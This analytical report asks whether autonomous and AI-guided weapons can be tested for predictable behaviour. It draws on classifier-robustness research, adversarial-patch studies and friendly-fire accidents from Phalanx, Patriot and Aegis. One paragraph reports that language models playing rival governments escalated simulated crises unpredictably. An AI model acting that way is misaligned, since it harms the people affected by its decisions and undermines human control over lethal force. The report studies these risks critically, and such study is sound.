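A classifier can pass its tests by relying on something that happens to appear with the target, as the wolf detector did with snow. Shaya looked for this in MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. He blacked out the middle of every image, including the whole vehicle, and trained and tested a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, a similar network scored 63.3% without the vehicle, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

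An ordinary test does not show how much a network depends on the background. Shaya compared two networks that each scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR radar images. With the vehicle removed, the first still scored 73.3%. The second scored 79.2%, even though it had learned from about 180,000 radar images beforehand.

This dependence reduced accuracy when the surroundings changed. A network trained to recognise the 40 vehicles in two simple landscapes was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those landscapes, but only 22.8% of the time in a factory area, a city and woodland. Hiding everything except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. But it was not the main cause of the drop, because accuracy with the background hidden still fell from 94.7% in the simple landscapes to 30.8% in the new settings. Testers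 who find and remove one misleading correlation may therefore not have solved the problem.

### Deliberate deception

Camouflage has long fooled people. A classifier is also vulnerable to an adversarial patch, a computer-designed pattern that is meant to disrupt the classifier's output and may look meaningless to a person.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested such patches on pictures of uncrewed attack boats, as a camera defending a port might see them. When the attacker knew the detector or its general type, the patches hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts. When the attacker designed them using a different type of detector, they hid it in only 5–8%. None of 420 attempts made the detector label an attack boat as a harmless one. Each rate came from fewer than 40 images, and the patches were only digital.

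Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed their adversarial patches and photographed them from above. A patch on a car's roof reduced the detector's score for the car to between about 20% and 34% of its normal level. Patches placed around the car worked best in simulation, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. The researchers knew everything about the detector, an older model, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to what an average enemy could do. The change in ranking still suggests that testers who rank deceptions in simulation may prepare for the wrong one.

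An enemy may not need any of this. Reifschneider notes that Houthi forces in Yemen have put dummies aboard attack boats and used fishing boats as camouflage. To detect such disguises, he compared what a boat looked like with how it moved. A check on how fast pleasure boats approached the port flagged 94–95% of simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots. When combined with a check on overall speed, it raised an alarm in 12.3% of encounters with real pleasure boats.

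That rate may be tolerable for alerting a guard, but a weapon that fired at every alarm would attack about one in eight of the pleasure boats it encountered. An enemy who hides among civilians can therefore cause wrongful attacks even when the disguise fails, because the defender's countermeasure makes ordinary civilians look suspicious.

### Scores that look like probabilities

An operator might read a tank score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the object is a tank. This is correct only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a detector that is right about 80% of the time when its score is 0.8, and warns that calibration often breaks down when conditions change.

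*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that softmax outputs satisfy the basic rules of probability but may still be poorly calibrated, meaning far from the true frequencies. In one example, a network that classified pictures by whether they contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1.

A model's confidence score may not warn the user when its accuracy falls. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026), a model that identifies crops in satellite images lost up to 66 percentage points of accuracy at one site when it received images from outside the growing season, while its average confidence hardly changed. The typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.027 to 0.463. A measure of how widely the model spreads its score across the possible answers did increase, so the output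 contained some warning, but not in the confidence figure that a user would normally read. Identifying crops is very different from identifying tanks, but a drone with the same weakness, set to strike when its confidence reaches 0.9, would keep striking after its accuracy had collapsed.

Correcting confidence scores can also be difficult. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied infrared drone images in which a person typically filled less than 0.1% of the picture. A standard method of improving calibration increased the calibration error in all three groups of images they examined, for example from 0.0689 to 0.0761 where people stood out least from the background. The method counts a detection as wrong if the detector's box overlaps too little with the true one. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an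 overlap score of only 0.30, so the method counts it as wrong and lowers the detector's confidence. Zhang and Su reduced the calibration error by measuring the distance between the boxes instead. Without such a change, a drone that should hold its fire near people might treat a real person as a doubtful detection.

Developers cannot rely on specialised training to fix this either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models first trained on satellite images with general-purpose models. Averaged over four sets of images, the satellite models had larger calibration errors for every kind and degree of image damage in the comparison.

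A threshold of 0.9 would not be safe even if the scores were calibrated. A calibrated score of exactly 0.9 means an error rate of one in ten, which is a thousand times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example of drone trials.

### Weapons that keep learning

Most of these results concern frozen models, whose weights stay the same after training. A frozen classifier may be opaque, but soldiers use the same one that testers evaluated. If it passes 29,956 trials without an error, the result applies to every copy with the same weights, as long as the operational profile does not change.

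A classifier that keeps learning in use changes its weights, so after a month the weapon is no longer the same system that passed its trials. It might be better, but as with any new version, the old trials cannot show whether it is. If each drone in a fleet learns from its own flights, initially identical drones will gradually come to differ, and each would need its own tests.

Learning during a war is also difficult because nobody is there to label the pictures. A common technique is to treat the model's own confident answers as correct and train on them. Suppose a drone gives a lorry under a tarpaulin a score of 0.95 for being a tank. It adds the picture to its examples of tanks, and the next lorry under a tarpaulin scores even higher. An enemy who understood the process could use decoys to cause such errors deliberately.

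Developers can try to exclude unfamiliar objects from the updates. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) examined four methods that adapt an image classifier to new conditions while it is in use. On standard sets of everyday images, the methods designed to handle unknown objects filtered them out imperfectly, so the classifiers partly adapted to objects they should have ignored.

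Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, go further and reject the assumption that testing ensures predictability, because people do not understand the inner workings of these systems. That seems too sweeping, since Butler and Finelli treated software as a black box and could still calculate what a given number of tests would show about its failure rate. But their method requires the software to stay the same during and after the tests, so Colijn and Podar's warning about weapons that adapt themselves is more convincing.

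Conditions can still change after a model's weights are frozen. Colijn and Podar point out that a model becomes less accurate as a conflict moves away from its training data, for instance when soldiers change their uniforms. An army can deal with this by collecting pictures in the field, retraining the model at a base, testing the new version and then freezing it again. The army will react more slowly than an enemy who can change a paint scheme overnight, but it will know which version of the model its evidence applies to.

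### Do learned weapons need rules of their own?

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules will miss failures specific to AI if they treat weapons that learn from data like simpler autonomous weapons. Existing rules developed around weapons such as Harpy, whose simple tracking functions the paper describes as predictable. A model trained on data may fail in unfamiliar surroundings for reasons its users cannot inspect, and its performance may drift after delivery.

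The paper proposes extra oversight for any system that meets two conditions:

- Methods such as neural networks are necessary for the system to function, and they create risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings.
- AI contributes to decisions or advice about the use of lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

Harpy does not meet these conditions, but a drone that uses a classifier to find tanks does. A classifier that only recommends targets to a pilot may also meet them, which is reasonable because the classifier is no easier to test in that role.

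For such systems, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want international standards that set thresholds for performance under changed conditions and require developers to document failures that appear only after deployment. Each government would run its own tests, and a standing body would revise the standards as the technology changed. Their clearest example of a gap is in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for a review after a model is updated but, according to the paper, does not define how large an update must be to require a review or how often to re-evaluate a model that keeps learning.

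Many defence officials see AI weapons as an extension of earlier automation and think that existing requirements for testing, training and sound design cover them. The strongest argument for this view is that rules should concern what a weapon does, not how engineers built it. Killing a family on a bus is equally harmful whether the cause is a badly written rule or a badly trained network. A single limit on wrongful engagements would apply to both, and a manufacturer could not avoid it by changing or renaming the technology. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also make older weapons sound more predictable than they are, since Harpy's users cannot foresee which radar it will strike.

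This reply is convincing about the standard that weapons should meet, but less so about the evidence needed to show that they meet it. Testers can assume that a mine that fires under one load would also fire under a heavier one, and engineers can sometimes prove that a written rule overrides everything else in a drone's software. Neither shortcut works for a classifier whose accuracy can fall from 96.8% to 22.8% in a new landscape. To show that it meets the same standard, testers would have to try it in places it has never seen, with the background removed and against deliberate deception, and repeat much of the work for each new version. A general rule could require all this testing, but it would have to say so explicitly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves put performance in realistic conditions ahead of explanations of how a model works, so the two sides may disagree less than they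 seem to.

### Drones in groups

Testing becomes even harder when drones react to one another, as in a swarm, where they coordinate without a person steering each one. If ten drones can each be in one of ten states, such as searching, following a vehicle or returning to base, the swarm has ten billion possible joint states. Testing one per second would take about 317 years.

If the drones ignored each other, testers would only need to put one of them through its ten states. If the drones reacted to each other but were interchangeable, only the number in each state would matter, and testing all 92,378 cases would take just over a day. Usually it also matters where each drone is and which others it can communicate with, so testing only those cases isn't enough.

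A small rule about cooperation can greatly change what a swarm does. Suppose a drone on its own wrongly attacks a bus in 1 of 100 encounters, and its designers add the rule "join any attack that another drone begins". With ten drones near the bus, the chance that at least one makes the mistake, and so all ten attack, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Testing a single drone would still give 1%, because it would have no other drone to follow.

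The designers could instead require six of the ten to agree before any of them attacks. If their errors were independent, the chance of a wrongful attack would fall to about 2 in 10 billion. But the drones run the same classifier and are looking at the same bus, so an unusual roof rack that misleads one will probably mislead most of the others. In the worst case, the risk goes back to 1%.

Redundancy works much better against the loss of individual drones. If each of ten drones has an independent 70% chance of reaching its area and the mission needs only three, the chance that enough will arrive is 99.8%. This is a good reason to call swarms robust, and it makes a swarm's arrival more predictable than a single aircraft's, but it doesn't help predict what the surviving drones will attack.

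#### What real swarms have shown

In October 2016, three US Navy fighter jets released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The drones had no leader. The Department of Defense announced that they had made decisions collectively, flown in formation and adjusted when members of the group dropped out. This supports the argument that redundancy makes a swarm more reliable. But it was one flight of one swarm, not 103 independent trials. By the zero-failure formula, a single success shows at 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%.

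Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues tested local rules in practice in *Optimized Flocking of Autonomous Drones in Confined Environments* (2018). They flew 30 drones outdoors with no central control, each adjusting its course to nearby drones and obstacles. The flock stayed together without collisions, but only after the team had used an automated search to tune the rules for delays, disturbances and limited communication. Earlier models often left out these factors, which strongly affect how a group behaves. For example, a drone that reacts to where its neighbour was half a second ago can overcorrect and make its neighbour overcorrect too. This can set the whole flock swinging back and forth, a fault that would never appear in a drone flying alone.

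Neither test involved choosing targets or dealing with enemy interference. Roy Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, of the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, report in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that researchers face problems with no known optimal solution when drones must explore an area and divide up tasks against an opponent. A swarm can be predictable without being optimal, and designers could choose a crude rule because it is easier to test. But they would give up some of the flexibility that makes swarms attractive, and an enemy might find a crude rule easier to exploit.

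### Weapons directed by language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could in principle direct a weapon by reading reports and orders and issuing commands. Its testers would face a far wider range of inputs than testers of a classifier, because an order can be worded in countless ways and a small change of wording may change the response. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a ban on AI systems that issue battlefield commands to soldiers, partly because people tend to trust fluent answers too much.

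The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded that Anthropic remove safeguards against using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February 2026, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026). The company said publicly that month that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", although it thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

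Anthropic's statement carries some weight because a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to disparage it. But Anthropic was also defending a refusal, and it offered a judgement about the models of the time, not a measured error rate. The next day, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), issued by the campaign group he chairs, the Future of Life Institute, praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for supporting meaningful human control over lethal force. A developer could support such control however reliable its models were.

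The closest well-known experiments have tested strategic decisions, not control of a weapon. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the governments of rival countries in simulated crises. All five escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and a simulated government has far more freedom than a drone with a limited list of targets. The results are a reason to test newer models carefully, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model controlling a weapon would strike the wrong vehicle.

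## Do complex weapons fail less predictably in service than simple ones?

Weapons in service face enemies, allies, faulty equipment and tired crews all at once, a combination that few trials reproduce. Their accidents therefore help test whether weapons become less predictable as they become more complex. Haug and colleagues write that the anti-radiation missile, a class in which they include Israel's Harpy, has "historically worked without flaw". They also describe the US Navy's Aegis combat system as reliable despite its great complexity because its parts are loosely connected.

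### Harpy and other radar-seeking weapons

Harpy searches an area for radar emissions and dives on their source. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identified four loitering weapons in service that could find and attack targets on their own. Harpy was the oldest of the four and the only one without a mode that keeps a person in control.

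Haug and colleagues cite no source for the claim that such weapons have worked flawlessly. Supporting it for Harpy would require published figures on how many had flown in combat, what each one struck and how many found no target. SIPRI's survey has no such figures, and its only account of combat use is of Harop, a later version. Azerbaijan used Harop in April 2016 against six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. A person reportedly controlled those attacks, so we can learn little from them about how well Harpy chooses targets.

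A lack of reported failures is weak evidence when nobody knows the number of uses, because that number is needed to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. By the zero-failure formula, ten launches without a failure would put the rate below 26% at 95% confidence, and a hundred would put it below 3%.

The public record of other anti-radiation missiles, which also home on radar signals, contradicts the claim. In April 1972, American aircraft off North Vietnam mistakenly fired two Shrike missiles that hit the American warship USS *Worden* and killed a sailor. In April 1999, a HARM missile fired during the Kosovo war hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, which was not a party to the conflict. In March 2003, an American F-16 fired a HARM at a US Patriot air defence battery in Iraq.

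In the *Worden* and Iraq incidents, the missile's seeker apparently worked as designed but homed on a friendly radar. More bench tests of the seeker would not have prevented this. Any weapon that homes on radar can hit the wrong radar, so this type of mistake was easy to foresee, though nobody could have predicted when it would happen or who would be hit. Harpy resembles the mine in this respect. Pilots launched the earlier missiles at what they took to be enemy radars, whereas Harpy's users may launch it before any radar has switched on.

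### Phalanx

The Phalanx gun has a radar and a short list of rules. According to SIPRI, its computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on course, and whether its speed is within set limits. If all three conditions are met and the gun is in automatic mode, it fires.

Most guns of this kind have no identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, because one that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

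Phalanx has been involved in at least three accidents at sea:

- In October 1989 the gun on USS *El Paso* shot down a target drone during an exercise and then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds hit another American ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer.
- In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett*, set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and sprayed the *Missouri*. The Navy described the damage as superficial.
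- In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* fired at a gunnery target during an exercise west of Hawaii and hit the American A-6E aircraft that was towing it, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996). Both airmen ejected safely.

The first two accidents involved the same gap, which is that none of the rules covers what lies behind the target. Anyone could find this gap by reading the rules, and a trial with a second ship nearby would have made the danger obvious. The 1991 case is harder to explain fully. Chaff drifts slowly, so by SIPRI's description it should have failed the speed check. The crew can adjust the speed limits, but the public account doesn't give the settings.

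A Japanese inquiry blamed the gunnery officer and the captain for the 1996 accident in which a Japanese warship shot down a U.S. Navy plane with its Phalanx gun, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The order to fire was premature, an error that no test of the gun would have corrected. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that suspicion first fell on a mechanical failure in the Phalanx, and critics of autonomous weapons often list the accident as a machine's mistake.

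Leaving a Phalanx gun on standby can also be fatal. The frigate USS *Stark* had its Phalanx on standby in May 1987, when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a land-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects over a wide area, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed and flight path. According to MIT Technology Review, operators see these classifications as icons on a screen. In automatic mode, the system can launch without a separate order to fire.

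During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

According to the British findings summarised in The Register (2004), the Tornado's IFF had failed, and the American crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped it recognise a friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's accident summary also criticised the software for defining anti-radiation missiles to include types from all over the world, when a definition based on what Iraq was known to have would have been safer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

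Automation played a more direct part in the loss of the F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). An officer who believed a missile was coming ordered the launchers to be made ready, but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and almost certainly stopped every one. In its unclassified summary, the board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to complex chains of events and acknowledged that the data was often insufficient to establish exact causes. It still identified three shortfalls. IFF performed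 very poorly, batteries were often cut off from the wider air picture, and a largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit airspace with many friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. When friendly sorties outnumber missiles by that much, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If Patriot had recognised every missile and mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported nine real missiles and 41 friendly aircraft. It actually shot down two aircraft, killing three people. That is one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, which is better than the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example of drone trials.

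Testers would have needed about 61,000 error-free sorties to show in advance that the rate was below 1 in 20,500, and no peacetime trial is that large. But one cause of this rare outcome was common enough for testing to find. The Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

A simpler proposed remedy was to bar Patriot crews from firing at aeroplanes. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was no reason to fire at any. Such a rule would probably not have saved either aircrew, because the software had labelled both aircraft as missiles.

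### Aegis

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It can fire automatically, but according to SIPRI, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship missiles. In each of the system's two best-known accidents, the captain decided to fire. The accidents are therefore evidence about people using a complex weapon, and only indirectly about autonomous weapons.

#### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

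On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its sensor data was accurate. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

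One reason was an awkward control for reading aircraft IFF codes. An operator marked an area on the display, and the mark stayed there until someone moved it by hand. The operator had marked the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so the military code he read may have come from an aircraft on the ground. Once he announced that the aircraft was an F-14, most of the team accepted it.

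A petty officer then reported that the aircraft was losing height, although the readout at his station would have shown it climbing. The investigators' medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person under stress perceives what he already expects. The officer who advised the captain passed the report on without checking his own readout. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

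The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. If he was right, a clearer display might have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have changed the captain's decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and left him less than five minutes to act. That would make the lack of time and the practice of treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile more important causes.

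The US Navy was in effect investigating itself, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* also provides evidence that a better judgement was possible. It reports that specialists aboard the nearby frigate USS *Sides* correctly identified the airliner's commercial code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

Aegis would rightly have passed a bench test of its radar. Testers could have found the problem with its displays only by putting a tired crew through a gun battle with airliners overhead. Crist recommended similar exercises to measure how crews perform under overload. The Pentagon also promised to modify the displays and introduce psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

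#### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18F for an anti-ship missile and shot it down as it prepared to land on the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The jet's crew ejected. About a minute later, a second missile from the cruiser passed just behind another F/A-18F. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

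This time the equipment was partly to blame. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of IFF and of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The failures had gone on for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy traced the IFF problem partly to Aegis software and also found it on other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting such faults.

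In the 2003 and 2024 cases, and in that of the *Vincennes*, the inquiries found several kinds of fault at once.

| | Tornado, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 | F/A-18F, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and displays | Overly broad definition of a missile | Altitude missing from the large screens | Aegis faults that affected IFF |
| Identification | No IFF reply | Military code wrongly linked to the airliner | Intermittent IFF and Link 16 |
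| Crew | Inexperienced and reliant on the system | Climb reported as a descent | Unaware that IFF was down; calls to cease fire ignored or unheard |
| Doctrine and command | Training to trust the software | Unidentified aircraft assumed hostile | Ship with its strike group for only 7 of the previous 45 days |

#### Is Aegis loosely connected?

Haug and colleagues class Aegis as a disjunctive system, in which each part can be tested separately. That may fairly describe how engineers build and maintain it, but identifying an aircraft is a conjunctive task in their model. It requires combining the aircraft's radar track, IFF reply, Link 16 report and answer to radio warnings, and any of these can change how the others are interpreted. They do acknowledge that separately tested parts still have to be assessed together.

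Their claim that Aegis is reliable is harder to check. American ships had fired about 220 missiles in the Red Sea fighting by January 2025, according to the head of the US surface fleet. The *Gettysburg* fired two of them, just under 1%, at friendly jets. No Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship in that period, so Aegis appears to have been very good at protecting ships. It was less reliable at avoiding friendly aircraft, which matters at least as much when judging predictability in crowded airspace.

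### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out as if the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the cooling water it needed.

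Perrow thought two properties made such accidents likely. The first, interactive complexity, means parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second, tight coupling, means each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely disrupts another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults will occasionally combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the design, even if they are rare.

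Testing parts one at a time does little to prevent such accidents. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that might interact. Safeguards can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a ship wrongly fires at a friendly jet only if IFF, the data link and the crew all fail, and each fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in 8,000 encounters. If a shared fault makes IFF and the data link always fail together, and the crew still fails independently, all three fail once in 400 encounters.

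The *Vincennes* incident fits Perrow's account well. A stationary mark on a display, odd weather and a late airliner were each harmless alone. Patriot fits less well, because the weakness of IFF was neither hidden nor surprising. One difficulty with the theory is that Perrow gave no scale for complexity or coupling, and both are easy to find after an accident.

#### Scharre on autonomous weapons

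Scharre applied the theory in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security. He argued that autonomous weapons combine complex software with tight coupling, since they can act faster than anyone can intervene. War makes failures more likely because an enemy is trying to cause them.

His main concern is how much damage follows the first mistake. A person who approves each shot may stop when something looks wrong. A faulty autonomous weapon can keep attacking until someone notices and switches it off or it runs out of ammunition. If it attacks every ten seconds and its users need five minutes to react, it will make about 30 attacks before they stop it. A fleet with the same software multiplies that number.

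The *Gettysburg* incident partly supports this argument. The crew fired a second time while a voice on the radio was calling "Stop shooting at us", so human intervention was slow, but it came before the ship fired at a third jet.

#### Can good organisations prevent such accidents?

A rival school of research holds that well-run organisations can operate dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines American aircraft carriers, which launch and land jets on a crowded deck with young crews who change constantly. It attributes their low accident rate to incessant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even junior sailors can halt a landing. The US Navy has also never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE, the strict safety programme it introduced after losing USS *Thresher*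 in 1963.

In *Army of None*, Scharre contrasts the Aegis community, which trains intensively and uses automation to carry out decisions that officers have already thought through, with the Patriot crews of 2003. His explanation of Aegis's good record rests more on people than on loosely connected parts. He doubts that this success would carry over to fully autonomous weapons, because high-reliability organisations depend on people who notice something odd and change course. People can still carefully design, test and restrict an autonomous weapon, but they can't easily intervene during an attack.

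The *Gettysburg* was protecting an aircraft carrier, the classic case of a high-reliability organisation. Janes quotes the Navy as citing a lack of integrated training, of cohesion across the strike group and of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up to correct an error. According to high-reliability theory, good organisations need these habits to prevent accidents, so what happened is consistent with the theory. The accident also shows how quickly a ship's crew can lose those habits in a long war.

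### AI-guided drones

In 2017 SIPRI found machine learning for target recognition only in experimental research. Within a few years, small drones with trained image software were flying in combat in Ukraine. Most of them are not fully autonomous weapons, because a pilot still chooses the target. Their software may take over one or more of these tasks:

- Terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the video and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link.
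- Navigation without satellite signals, in which the drone compares the ground below with stored images.
- Detection, in which the software points out possible vehicles or people and the pilot decides what to do about them.

A few reports describe drones that also select and attack targets without a person. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, including the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel did not establish that one had killed anybody in that mode, and STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that it attacks without an operator's command. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the Scout drone it manufactures could recognise 64 types of military object and had carried out some autonomous attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U,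 could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured V2Us, which can reveal the hardware and software but not how often the drone attacked the right target.

#### Hit rates

The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025), which reports that autonomous navigation over the final stretch raises the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may use the better drones for better targets. Estimates of the starting point also differ. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute wrote in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian drones steered by video failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% reached them. If the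 starting point is 40%, a rise to 70% is still large but less than a doubling.

A hit rate does not show what happened in the attacks that missed. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine. If 75% of the drones carrying them hit their targets, more than 8,000 would not. Most of those would presumably crash in a field, but a tracker can drift from a tank to another vehicle when smoke or a tree briefly hides the tank. No public count separates strikes on the wrong target from harmless misses.

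#### Jamming and changed ground

Terminal guidance helps against radio jamming because the drone no longer needs the pilot's signal. It does not help if jamming starts before the pilot has found a target. Many units have adopted a simpler solution, a drone that trails a thin optical fibre, which no radio jammer can affect.

Camera navigation has different weaknesses. Snow, ploughing and shelling change the ground, fog and darkness hide it, and open water has few landmarks. Testers can measure these effects by flying the same route in different seasons, but armies rarely publish the results.

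*The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril describes failures as a normal part of rapid development. Reports like this seldom make clear whether the fault was in the AI, the airframe or the radio.

Much simpler weapons have failed just as abruptly. Excalibur, an artillery shell with no learned component, steers by satellite signals to coordinates chosen by its crew. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Excalibur's accuracy fell because the enemy changed the conditions of use, which can happen to simple and complex weapons alike.

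### Comparing unlike weapons

Accident records cannot show which type of weapon fails more often, because armed forces rarely publish how many times they have activated Phalanx, launched Harpy or sent out an AI-guided drone. The known failures are also a biased sample. A navy has to hold an inquiry if it shoots down its own jet, but there may be no witness to report that a drone destroyed the wrong lorry behind enemy lines.

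The weapons also do different jobs. Patriot had to pick out nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties. A weapon that fired at everything that crossed its sensor, as a mine does, would have attacked them all. The older automatic guns have operated in unusually favourable conditions. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, note that systems such as Phalanx stay close to their users, cover a limited area and have simple target profiles. Their users can usually see what is nearby and switch them off. A long-range drone with the same error rate on each target would be more dangerous because nobody would be beside it.

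Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread a display, but a better display might have prevented the mistake. Defenders of automation can count the case as human error, while critics can count it as a failure of a complex system, and both would be partly right.

The record gives modest support to the narrower claim that complex weapons fail in ways that are harder to specify beforehand and harder to explain afterwards. People could have predicted that an anti-radiation missile might hit a friendly radar. Hardly anyone would have predicted the sequence of events that destroyed Flight 655, and the inquiry never fully explained why a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending. But solar activity set off simple sea mines in 1972 in a way their users had not foreseen, and the IFF trouble in the complex Patriot system was an old and familiar fault.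 Less predictable failures are also not necessarily more harmful, since mines injure or kill thousands of people a year in an entirely familiar way.

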